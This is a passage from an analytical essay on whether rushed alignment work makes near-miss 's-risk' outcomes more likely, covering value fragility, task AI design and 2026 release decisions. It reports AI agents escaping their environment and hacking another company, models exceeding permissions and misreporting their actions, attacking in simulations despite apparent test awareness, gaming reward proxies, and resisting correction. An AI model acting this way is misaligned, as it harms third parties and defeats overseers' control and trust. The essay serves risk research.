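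The effect is even clearer with an approximation that Cotton-Barratt recommends for its simplicity, in which *D* is equally likely to fall in any doubling within some range. If the range is 1 to 10,000 and *k* is still 4, the near-miss risk is:

ln 4 / ln 10,000 ≈ 15%

The chance of a near miss is the same for every effort from 4 to 10,000, so the curve has a long flat top. Halving the effort anywhere on it moves 7.5 percentage points from success to near misses and another 7.5 from near misses to wide misses, and raises expected suffering by 0.06 whatever *N* is.

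Cotton-Barratt says that a flat distribution is never exactly right, and people may know enough about alignment to rule out parts of the range. But great uncertainty about alignment's difficulty weakens the idea that there is one particularly dangerous place to stop. Even with that uncertainty, haste is still harmful in this model, mainly because it makes success less likely.

### How much harder it is to get values right

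The ratio *k* determines how wide the near-miss region is. If getting an AI's values right takes only a little more work than getting them close, projects will rarely stop in between. If it takes much more, most projects that get close will stop there.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare safety to darts to explain why the last part of alignment could be very hard. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Hubinger's essay gives another reason. People can still check what present models do by reading a record of it, but they may be unable to tell whether a system much smarter than they are has done something wrong. If so, the methods that get an AI's values close to right may be of little use for getting them the rest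 of the way.

If *k* is 10 and the standard deviation is 1 again, the peak of the near-miss curve moves from 20 to about 32, and its height rises from 51% to 75%. A project at an effort of 40 has a 74% chance of a near miss and an 18% chance of success. Halving its effort reduces near-miss risk slightly, to 70%, and lowers expected suffering if *N* is greater than about 3.9, whereas the same halving was harmful for any *N* when *k* was 4. The drastic cut to 5 now lowers expected suffering if *N* is greater than about 1.3.

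Cappelen and his co-authors also make an argument that matches the most extreme version of the model. They imagine a rock climber, four feet off the ground and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further, and it would be kinder not to give it to her. They argue that AI safety measures could be like the chalk, since postponing the first serious failure means the AI will be more powerful when it happens.

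Their argument is about power, while the near-miss argument is about how close the AI's values are to human ones. Still, a climber who can't reach the top is like a project with infinite *k*, for which the near-miss curve never comes down. More effort then only turns wide misses into near misses, which raises expected suffering if *N* is greater than 1. But alignment may succeed, just as some climbers reach the top. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, partly because it depends on people who make mistakes, such as programmers and regulators. That is a good reason to expect *k* to be large or effort to be limited, but it doesn't show that success is impossible.

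Mathematical work also suggests that giving an AI nearly correct values may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who train an AI until its ratings of possible states of the world differ from human ratings in at most some fraction of cases. The paper then examines whether an AI that passes this test could still be catastrophic, meaning that it brings about the worst state by human standards as it gets better at pursuing its goals.

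Their example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The AI agrees with people about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so this single mistake makes the crash its highest-rated outcome. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an AI that made one mistake would disagree with people about less than 0.1% of them.

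Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, and don't rate all states the same, then allowing any disagreement leaves room for a catastrophic AI. The result is milder if some states are perfect, because a catastrophic AI must then underrate all of them as well as overrate the worst state. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, a catastrophic AI would have to be wrong about at least 101 settings. In a version of the model with continuous states, catastrophic value functions can pass the test however strict it is.

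These theorems show that a disastrous near miss is possible, but they don't give its probability. If a single mistake at the junction gave the top rating to a random setting, it would cause a crash one time in four. It would also be harmless one time in four, because the setting chosen would be the one people already prefer. The mathematics gives reason to doubt that any distance from the right values is safe, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *k* or *N*.

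### What the model leaves out

The model treats alignment as a single quantity that passes through a fixed order of outcomes, though an AI might learn some values well and others not at all, and some designs might avoid near misses altogether. It also assumes that an AI stays aligned once the work is finished. Under the model, the project in Tomasik's SignFlip example would be a success until its objective flips. Redundant checks help prevent such a flip, but more effort spent describing values does not.

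The model also simplifies by giving every near miss the same weight. Near misses that involve reversal may get worse as a project approaches success and its description of human values improves, while milder ones, such as an AI with a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind, may get less bad. The worst place to stop could therefore come earlier or later than in the model.

Near-miss risk also depends on how hard the AI pursues its goals. Cross and colleagues describe one optimizer that gradually shifts probability towards states the AI rates highly. If all four settings at the junction start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at zero optimizing power, 31% at a power of 1, 70% at 10 and 99% at 50. The error in the AI's values is the same throughout. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction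 of their options instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer that chose from the top half at the junction would cause a crash half the time. In the two-threshold model, such designs would lower *N* without changing the amount of alignment effort.

The model also assumes that a project chooses its level of effort without learning anything along the way. Suppose a team at an effort of 20 could tell that its AI's values were still alien. *D* would then have to be greater than 20 and the second threshold above 80, so doubling the effort to 40 would produce a near miss with 66% probability and could not produce a success. If the team could tell instead that the values were close but not right, doubling its effort would lead to success half the time and could do no harm. Good tests of an AI's values could therefore matter as much as the amount of effort, though a team that knew its AI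 was a near miss would presumably not deploy it voluntarily.

Finally, the model counts only suffering. Tomasik points out that many people see major benefits in alignment despite near misses, because without it no AI would try to create happiness or the other things they value. To include this in the model, suppose the happiness in a successful future is worth 10 on the same scale, and the other outcomes contain none. The weight for success then changes from 0.2 to −9.8, and the drastic cut from 40 to 5 is an improvement only if *N* is greater than about 28. If happiness cannot make up for suffering, the threshold stays at about 3.

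## Whether alignment work has to pass through near misses

The two-threshold model assumes that alignment effort first brings an AI's values close to human ones and then makes them right. If that order is wrong, a project that stops early is not especially likely to end in a near miss. Every attempt might produce values far from human ones until one succeeds, or designers might choose a kind of AI that fails in other ways.

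### The "deep pit" around success

The LessWrong post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* asks whether a future in which humanity survives would be closer to a utopia or a dystopia. Two commenters disagree about where failed alignment leads. The first expects that if humanity survives, a single AI will probably be in charge, its alignment will be a near miss, and it will create a lot of suffering. This commenter calls alignment "finicky" and says there is a "deep pit around the peak".

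The second commenter thinks that failed attempts typically end in one of two ways. In one, the AI games a proxy, a simple stand-in for what people want. For example, if people press a button to reward the AI for doing what they ask, it might learn to keep the reward signal on instead. In the other, a goal-seeking process that arose inside the AI, which the commenter calls a "daemon", takes over and pursues its own, probably completely alien goals. Either way, the usual result is a universe without people. Specifying a person takes a complicated description, and a proxy will not be firmly tied to that description.

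The first commenter replies that these are cases of extinction, so they don't show what is likely if humanity survives. The second then appeals to Bayes' theorem. Let *q* be the probability that alignment succeeds, and *r* the probability that people survive if it fails. If people always survive a success, then:

P(alignment failed, given that people survive) = (1 − *q*)*r* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

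The second commenter thinks that *q* is "not that low" and that *r* is far below 1. The first thinks that *q* is extremely low and that many misaligned AIs would leave people alive. Neither gives numbers, but their views could be far apart. For example, if *q* is 30% and *r* is 5%, only about 10% of the futures with survivors follow a failure. If *q* is 1% and *r* is 20%, about 95% do.

For the argument about haste, the overall chance of failing and leaving survivors matters more than the chance of failure given survival. That overall chance is 3.5% with the first pair of numbers and about 20% with the second. Even a 3.5% chance could account for most of the expected suffering if near misses are bad enough. Survival is also an imperfect sign of a near miss. The AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example could replace humanity with badly built minds that suffer greatly, and no people would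 survive.

Another commenter in the same thread argues that in most ruthless struggles between AIs, people would be a burden and would soon die out. They would last only if the AIs had some constraint against human extinction, which would be a kind of alignment, "perhaps incomplete/broken". On this view, a lasting dystopia with people in it nearly always means that some alignment work succeeded. Someone replies that the competing AIs might themselves be able to suffer, so a dystopia doesn't need people. This reply is a reason to expect more suffering from wide misses, but it doesn't affect the order premise.

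How hard an AI pursues a gamed proxy may also affect whether anyone survives. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson argues that most easily measured goals, if optimized hard enough, end with a universe full of molecular smiley faces. His example is an AI for law enforcement, and he sees no sharp line between education programmes, reducing lead pollution and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains. An AI too weak to go further might stop at rewiring brains, leaving people alive. The second commenter's prediction of a universe without people is therefore most convincing for very powerful AIs.

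### Values learned piece by piece

It is easiest to explain why outcomes would get worse just short of success if an AI picks up human values one at a time. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which people care about several features of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Improving any feature uses limited resources. When the AI maximizes its goal, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value, because the AI can always move resources from that feature to one in its goal.

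In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. The best achievable world has about 3.32 units of each. An AI that maximizes happiness alone produces 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 of each. In the second case, the incomplete goal does more good than harm.

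The damage depends on how low the missing feature can go. If beauty could fall to −10 under the same limit on resources, the final total would be about −5.7. An AI that doesn't value people's survival might end up with no people. An AI that wants as many minds as possible, but doesn't value their wellbeing, could create a universe much worse than an empty one.

The model probably exaggerates this danger, because it assumes that making a feature worse always saves resources. Neglecting a mind takes fewer resources than looking after it, but torturing it takes effort. A missing concern for wellbeing should therefore lead to neglect rather than the deliberate torment in SignFlip, Tomasik's example of a reversed objective.

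A simple calculation shows how piecemeal learning could produce a near-miss curve. Suppose an AI acquires each human value independently with probability *f*, which grows with alignment effort. If one value makes it create minds and another makes it keep them well, the chance that it has the first without the second is:

*f*(1 − *f*)

This is zero when *f* is 0 or 1, and peaks at 25% when *f* is one half. If keeping minds well takes five separate values, the chance of wanting to create minds while lacking at least one of the five is *f*(1 − *f*⁵), which peaks at about 58% when *f* is 0.7 and is still 37% when *f* is 0.9. Requiring all five matches the first commenter's view that human life has many important aspects and missing even one or two is enough to make it bad.

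The assumption of independence matters a lot. Almost any record of people wanting children also shows that they want the children to be healthy, so an AI that learned one value from human behaviour would often learn the other. If it always learned them together, this kind of near miss would disappear.

Slightly wrong values could also lead to an empty universe rather than one full of suffering. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs an argument that human value is fragile. Right and slightly wrong values may agree about familiar options, but a powerful AI searches a much larger range of possibilities, where they disagree. The outcome it likes best might then be no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. A random arrangement would contain hardly any minds, so an AI with nearly right values would have much the same effect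 as a paperclip maximizer.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, and says it needs a fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. If slightly wrong values would still lead an AI to create vast numbers of minds, for instance, the outcome won't look like random matter. But some of Yudkowsky's own examples of fragile value involve no suffering. An AI whose values left out consciousness could build a flourishing civilization in which nobody feels anything. An AI whose values left out contact with reality might put people into machines that give them pleasant but false experiences. Yudkowsky would consider both futures terrible losses, but someone whose main concern is suffering might prefer either to a universe run by an indifferent AI.

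### Alignment in more than one dimension

In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares object that alignment "is not a single spectrum". An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Its behaviour could have many causes, some of which might stop producing nice behaviour once the AI is powerful enough to reshape the world.

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI comes to value for their own sake things that were at first only useful to it. It ends up with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like a conservationist's love of nature. People might see these drives as signs of humane values. Once the AI is far more intelligent than people, it might pursue its strange curiosity without being conscious, and preserve a version of humanity that it has edited to suit its tastes. They point out that even people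 who love nature might remove agonizing parasites from it if they could.

They also distinguish between an AI that has only some human values and one that has all of them but gives them little weight. The AI with all of them might eventually spend a small share of its resources on a good future for people, after satisfying its other desires. The AI with only some has no reason to, because good lives for people aren't among the things it wants. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they say that alignment needn't be perfect, and that designers who really understood their work could leave some room for error. But they don't expect a mostly aligned AI to produce a mostly good future.

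This objection refutes a very simple version of the order premise, in which an AI always gets closer to human values along the same path, from 10% aligned to 50% to 95%. Two projects could make the same effort and produce AIs with quite different mistakes. One AI might understand happiness but not freedom, and the other the reverse. A single number can't show which is closer to success unless there is some way to compare their mistakes.

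A weaker form of the premise can still be true. If an AI's values start far from the right ones and change gradually as people work on them, they have to pass through the surrounding region to reach them, however many dimensions there are. Having more dimensions can even make that region relatively larger. If the acceptable values form a ball, and near misses form a shell around it that extends 10% further from the centre, the shell has about a third of the ball's volume in three dimensions, 1.6 times its volume in ten, and nearly 14,000 times its volume in a hundred. In the hundred-dimensional case, developers who could get an AI's values somewhere within the shell's outer boundary, but had no finer control, would nearly always end up with a near miss.

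Developers don't choose values at random from a ball, so these figures aren't estimates. They only show that extra dimensions don't by themselves make near misses unlikely. But extra dimensions make it harder to say how bad the near-miss region is, because it could contain worlds full of misery, worlds with no minds and worlds that are merely dull. The objection complicates the order premise without refuting it, and is a stronger argument against the idea that all near misses are alike. A project could avoid the region entirely only if its AI's values changed in a sudden jump, or if the AI wasn't heading for full human values.

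### Pointing at what people mean

People might give an AI a goal that refers to what they want and let it work out the details, much as a passenger who can't describe the way to a hotel can give a taxi driver its name. In a note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think that with enough understanding, people should eventually be able to build an AI that knows what "do what we mean" means and wants to do it. The AI's goal would have to identify humanity, and then humanity's aims, perhaps as corrected by greater wisdom and knowledge.

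If this worked, an AI might jump from alien values to the right ones. The AI would pursue something else until its goal referred to people's intentions. It would then respect everything people care about, including novelty, even if nobody had thought to mention novelty. In the two-threshold model, *k* would be close to 1, since getting the values right would take hardly more work than getting them close. Near-miss risk would peak at about 4% if *k* were 1.1, compared with 51% if *k* were 4.

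However, the goal could refer to something slightly different from what its makers had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it takes many value-laden concepts to pick out the right idea of "humanity" and pursue its aims in the right way. In one of their other examples, an AI that counted all living things as nearly equal "people" might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. In another, an AI that looked only at the values of the 2020s might impose them on humanity for tens of thousands of years. In these cases the AI would jump to a near miss and pursue the mistaken goal as competently as it would have pursued the right one.

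It also matters whether the goal refers to what people want now or what they would want after more thought. One commenter under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argues that most bad human values come from mistakes about the world or about moral philosophy that people would correct if they thought further. An AI that followed people's corrected values would then avoid many cruel outcomes. Others in the thread doubt that people would want to correct themselves. People might instead use AI to make their present beliefs permanent, to show loyalty and gain status within their group. An AI that faithfully did what such people meant would be a technical success, but it could lock in the same mistakes as an AI with slightly wrong values.

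Yudkowsky and Soares think it is much more important in practice to make an AI that lets people change it when they realize they have made a mistake. If an AI reliably allowed this, near misses would be much less dangerous even if every project passed through them, because people could notice the error and keep working. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be hard to preserve as an AI becomes more capable, since the AI would have to accept changes that could defeat its present goals. They also think present methods are far too crude to produce a strong, lasting motivation to do what people mean. Pointing an AI at people's intentions may therefore be an exception to the order premise, but nobody knows how to do it reliably.

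### Staying away from the worst outcomes

Another approach is to avoid giving an early AI full human values. Yudkowsky proposes this in the Arbital entry on hyperexistential risk, his term for the risk that an AI causes something worse than extinction. He argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, meaning that no simple error could turn one into the other.

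Suppose designers have written down the true human value function, V, but aren't completely sure the AI will pursue it as intended. The AI can already rank possible futures exactly and find the best one. An AI that pursues −V needs the same ranking and search but looks for the worst future, so the designers have done nearly all the work of building the worst possible AI.

The patch mentioned earlier adds a decoy term, W, that makes a meaningless code on a piece of paper the worst possible event. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would remove this protection. A properly working AI would want to prevent the code from ever appearing, and it would realize that people have a reason to write the code, perhaps as a threat, only because W makes it matter. The easiest way to prevent the event is therefore to remove W from the objective of any successor it builds. The AI would be following the designers' own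 reasoning, since they added W to make a bad outcome less likely.

Yudkowsky considers changing the patch so that W refers to something people don't care about but which would happen at least once anyway, so removing W would no longer prevent it. The designers would also have to set W's weight carefully, so that the AI made a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting everything else. W would also have to keep a reversed AI fully occupied. If making the event happen once were enough, a reversed AI could do that with few resources and use the rest to minimize V.

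He prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI's goals. People build a task AI to do limited jobs. It avoids large effects that its operators haven't approved, so it doesn't need a list of everything people dread. If it were asked to build a bridge and its objective were reversed, it might cause as much unapproved change as possible, which could kill everyone. But nothing in its objective would make it prefer torture to simple destruction. The same is true if an error removes parts of the objective before reversing the rest.

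This doesn't make a task AI safe in other respects. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, because removing its internal limits could be enough. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34. A very similar calculator would give −34, and engineers deal with that by preventing errors, not by looking for a design far from every wrong answer. AI designers may have to treat extinction the same way, because so many possible AIs would cause it. Far fewer would cause fates worse than extinction, so designers may be able to stay well away from those.

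Yudkowsky concludes that an early task AI shouldn't try to learn human values in general. If its goal contains enough information to work out all of human value (V), it also contains enough to work out the minimum of V, the worst outcome by those values. This rules out pointing the AI at what people mean, at least for early systems. That method might avoid near misses in which one value is missing, but it puts all the information a reversed objective would need into the AI's goals.

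A task AI might still have to learn from examples which outcomes to avoid. Yudkowsky suggests that the people labeling these examples use a single "bad" label for death and anything worse. If they instead scored death at −1 and prolonged torture at −100, a reversed AI would learn to prefer torture. If both had the same score, it would have no reason to prefer either, and would probably choose whichever was easier. Bad outcomes that are better than death would also share a label, as things for the AI to notice and describe to its operators. Yudkowsky admits that an error might still lead the AI to the full value function in some less obvious way.

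The single label causes a problem even when the AI works properly. One reader of the Arbital entry points out that an AI forced to choose between human extinction and something worse wouldn't care which happened. Nor would it care whether a severely ill person who was begging to die died or went on suffering. How much this matters depends on how often an AI would face such choices, and a task AI could leave many of them to its operators.

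Another reader raises a more serious objection, which is that it's hard to learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue, because values are comparisons. To find out whether someone values a cheeseburger, an AI has to compare having one with not having one, and to find out whether they value being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. The reader asks whether the AI is supposed never to produce this information or only never to store it, or whether the problem is still unsolved.

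Labelling death and worse fates alike answers part of this objection. It leaves out the comparisons that would be most useful to a reversed AI, while still letting the AI learn about cheeseburgers and mild pain. But an AI that learned that a burn is worse than a scratch could probably guess what is worse still, and an AI trained on human writing would read about torture whatever labels it later received. Since Yudkowsky's proposal can't depend on keeping the AI ignorant, it has to keep this knowledge out of the AI's goals, so that reversing them doesn't automatically make the AI pursue the worst fates. Tomasik makes a similar distinction in his essay on Reducing Suffering, saying that an advanced AI would surely come to understand what people intended, and that the question is whether it would care.

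If designers can keep knowledge and goals separate in this way, a failed task AI would mostly resemble a wide miss, and more effort could lead to a working system without passing through the worst near misses. That would make the order premise false for this kind of AI. But Yudkowsky proposes task AI for early systems, and people may later want an AI that pursues human values in full. They would then still have to get past the near misses, though they might have better tools and more time to do so. The method also protects only against near misses from projects that adopt it.

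The order premise is therefore most plausible for projects that try to give an AI human values bit by bit, and it depends partly on what designers choose to build. Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses can probably do more good by promoting research on how to avoid them, including Yudkowsky's principle, than by trying to change how much ordinary alignment work gets done.

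## Where a hurried project is likely to stop

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks almost any developer would get close enough to human values to produce a near miss, and that only closing the remaining gap depends on patience. Critics of the argument about haste usually say that hurried developers would never get that close.

### What the obvious techniques achieve

Byrnes made this case in an online discussion started by Michael St Jules, who asked whether safety work that prevents extinction might make s-risks more likely. Byrnes considers three kinds of advanced AI: one that tries to do what people want, one that tries to do something "weirdly and vaguely related" to it, and one with a random goal. He doesn't think a random goal is likely, even if nobody worried about the long-term dangers of AI, because all developers want their AI to do what they intend and will try the obvious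 ways of achieving this. He expects those techniques to bring an AI's goals somewhere near human ones without making them right.

If so, haste hardly ever leads to a wide miss, because even an impatient developer gets past that stage. In the earlier formula for the effect of haste, *b* stands for the probability that moves from near misses to wide misses. Setting it to zero leaves:

change in expected suffering = *a*(*N* − *S*)

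The comparison no longer includes *W*, the suffering after a wide miss. Haste is harmful if a near miss involves more suffering than success, whether or not it also involves more than a wide miss. Byrnes's claim would therefore support the stopping premise and make the much-disputed severity premise unnecessary.

The obvious techniques also improve over time. A company that does no alignment research of its own can use what others have published, so a rushed project today starts from a better position than one in 2012. St Jules warns that research on how an AI could learn human values may contribute to a risky attempt later, even if safety researchers conclude that nobody should make one.

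Byrnes limits his claim to the kind of AI he works on and considers most likely. Other kinds of training might produce an AI with a hidden goal, and he accepts that this goal could be quite random even after reasonable efforts to prevent it. His example is an AI whose goal is an all-white field of view. If today's methods tend to fail this way, the obvious techniques could produce AIs that look almost aligned but are far from it.

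Byrnes compares alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye, a future that people want, has a high score. Some other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI that wants roughly what its makers want could cause an s-risk. A dart that misses the board scores zero, since a paperclip maximizer would presumably not want any minds in the universe, except perhaps its own. The true score may be lower, because an indifferent AI's workers and simulations might involve suffering. Better aim could do harm if the dart would otherwise miss the board. But Byrnes expects developers to hit the board anyway, so he thinks better aim will probably reduce s-risks.

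St Jules isn't convinced that developers will give an AI a goal even "vaguely related" to the right one, or that getting closer would help if they did. "Vaguely related" could describe anything between a random goal and the right one, so he sees no particular point at which more alignment work stops being dangerous. If the work is dangerous when the AI's goal is far from the right one because it makes the AI more interested in creating sentient minds, it could be dangerous for the same reason when the goal is close.

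A small model shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose the bullseye has a radius of 1, the board has a radius of 5, and the throws scatter around the centre in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in each direction. The chance of landing more than *r* from the centre is then exp(−*r*²/(2*σ*²)). In the table, the inner ring is the area between 1 and 2 from the centre.

| Scatter (*σ*) | Off the board | Outer board | Inner ring | Bullseye |
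|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 56% | 28% | 12% |
| 1 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 86% |

Someone with a scatter of 2 nearly always hits the board. Halving the scatter to 1 lowers the chance of hitting the board outside the bullseye from 84% to 61%, which fits Byrnes's view. But if the very negative scores are all in the inner ring, the same improvement raises the chance of getting one from 28% to 47%, which fits St Jules's. A hurried developer who settled for a scatter of 2 would then be less likely to cause the worst outcomes than a more patient one who reduced it to 1. The worst outcomes might well be in the inner ring if they are like SignFlip, which requires a detailed description of human values.

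### What buyers will accept

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a commercial reason to expect at least partial alignment. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he imagines developers trying to build a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner. A robot that only minimized dust might knock over ornaments and leave toys all over the floor. Garfinkel thinks getting it to clean properly is essentially an alignment problem, and that developers won't have a robot anyone would want to use until they solve it.

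A developer in a hurry to make money can't skip alignment altogether, but buyers may not demand more alignment than they can check. The owner of a cleaning robot will soon notice a broken vase, but has no way to find out what the robot would do if it controlled a galaxy. Weak alignment may be enough to sell a weak system, and the profits can then pay for a more powerful one that needs much better alignment.

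A company also faces less commercial pressure over an AI it never sells. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Such a model would still have to follow instructions to be useful. But if it mainly wrote code and ran experiments, its developers would have less reason to teach it what makes a person's life go well. If they lost control of it, the result might be closer to an indifferent AI than to MisconfiguredMinds, Tomasik's example of an AI that tries to create happy minds and gets them wrong.

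### Engineering skill and the freedom to wait

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers able to give an AI every value except novelty could almost surely also hold it back until they had finished. The same reasoning applies to any near miss that takes precise work, which is a strong reason to expect cruder failures. Human values are a small target, and landing right next to it takes nearly as much control over an AI's goals as hitting it. A team without that much control would probably miss by a long way, while a team that had it could probably also build an AI that waits for approval or accepts corrections.

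Yudkowsky and Soares add that racing against other developers would make it even harder to give an AI a deep desire to do what people mean. Even if an early AI somehow had this desire, they mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI began reflecting on its goals and modifying itself. A project that stopped at a near miss might therefore still end up with an AI whose values are far from what its developers intended.

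But a company that can hold an AI back may not feel free to. It might have a working off switch, know that its AI's values need another year of work, and deploy the AI anyway because a rival with a worse-aligned AI is three months behind. If the severity premise is true, this would be a terrible mistake, though the company might even think it was the responsible choice, since an almost aligned AI sounds better than an alien one.

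A skilled team could also stop work too early without any outside pressure, because it believed it had finished. Being able to stop an AI helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to.

The argument from skill also assumes that developers can't get close to human values without understanding how they did it. Training on huge amounts of human writing might give an AI roughly human values even if nobody knew how, and without necessarily giving the developers any control over it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple says current models are more aligned than he expected, though his lowest estimate of the existential risk from AI is still 5%. Experiments on trained models are better evidence than a researcher's opinion of how close the models' values are to human ones. For now, the argument from skill is convincing about carefully built near misses,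 such as an AI that lacks exactly one value, but much less convincing about near misses that developers reach by accident.

### Release decisions in 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how free companies are to wait. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing new model training for two weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI says it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28.

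A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

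The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came just before OpenAI's DevDay event and that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Anthropic has accepted delays too. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

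These decisions show that leading companies can wait when tests go badly, at least for a while. But OpenAI's summer pause delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by only a few weeks. If getting an AI's values right takes four times as much work as getting them close, a delay that short won't make much difference. And although OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to keep using that model's base for later versions while it worked on the faults.

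Competition could make future delays harder. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework, quoted by AINews, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Jackson thinks companies behind the leaders, such as Google and Meta, have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) write in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow down on their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the country can't pause because China won't.

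Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, and a fear about what executives will do is weaker evidence than the decision the companies had made to keep these models unreleased.

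However, delaying a release doesn't necessarily give a project more time for the alignment work that matters most here. That work has to be done while people can still correct the AI, and they could lose that ability during training or internal use. OpenAI has started to add checks at these earlier stages. It describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model such as GPT-6 Astra from internal use, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) These checks would give a company more chances to notice that it had stopped its alignment work too early.

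The tests that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release don't show whether it would have been a near miss or a wide miss, because a model of either kind could go beyond its instructions and mislead people about having done so.

### The missing 5%

Even if hurried projects get close to success, it isn't obvious how a small shortfall would lead to extreme suffering. The forum commenter mentioned earlier therefore wanted a more realistic example than SignFlip or MisconfiguredMinds of what could follow from doing 95% of the necessary research "rather than 110%", but nobody in the thread offered one.

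A reversed objective isn't a very good example of where a hurried project would stop, because a project could complete all the necessary research and still make a sign error. But the 110% figure includes a safety margin, and a project without that margin might skip extra checks for such errors. Byrnes argues that it's clearly better for one researcher to spend some time on what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit than for nobody to think about it. St Jules isn't especially worried about bit flips, which he considers unlikely and easy to avoid. If he is right, only a remarkably careless project would fail in this way after doing 95% of the work.

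Gloor's example of an AI that runs games and nature simulations full of overlooked minds better illustrates where a hurried project is likely to stop. A project might finish nearly everything else before working out which digital minds can suffer. The answer has little effect on whether an AI sells or follows instructions, so a company could easily postpone the question.

Such an AI is a believable result of stopping at 95%, but the suffering would be a side effect and could be much less intense than in SignFlip. It might not exceed the suffering of an indifferent AI's workers and experimental subjects. An AI that cared about people's considered views might also stop the simulations if people objected to them. So nobody has fully met the challenge. The believable route leads to a fairly mild near miss, and the route to a terrible one is unlikely. The argument about haste would be much stronger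 with a believable route to a terrible near miss.

### What a deadline cuts first

The kind of failure that haste causes also depends on which work a project cuts back. A hurried project could spend less time teaching the AI what people value, testing whether the teaching worked, or making sure people can correct the AI later.

A company would probably cut everyday values last, because they make its product useful. The cleaning robot example illustrates this point, which supports the stopping premise. The company could more easily neglect questions of value that make no difference to customers, such as which digital minds can suffer.

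Testing and monitoring are also easier to neglect, since customers don't see them until something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents became capable of breaking into another company before OpenAI had a reliable way to notice. According to Fortune, OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, and then added more monitoring of its agents.

Less testing might mostly add crude failures, though, which would support the counter-view that haste leads mainly to failures of that kind. Suppose that out of 100 finished AIs, 40 are wide misses, 40 are near misses and 20 are successes. Tests catch 90% of the wide misses and 30% of the near misses, and developers never deploy an AI that fails. They then deploy 4 wide misses and 28 near misses. Without tests they deploy 40 of each, so skipping the tests adds 36 wide misses and only 12 near misses. Both kinds of failure still become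 more common, so skipping tests is dangerous if the faulty AIs would otherwise be kept out of use.

The example assumes that wide misses are easier to catch. An AI with alien goals might pass if it knew that developers were testing it and understood what they wanted to see. Jackson describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation but attacked anyway, so the problem was still visible. A more strategic model might behave better when it suspected a test. If tests caught only 30% of wide misses, the same share as near misses, skipping the tests would add 12 failures of each kind.

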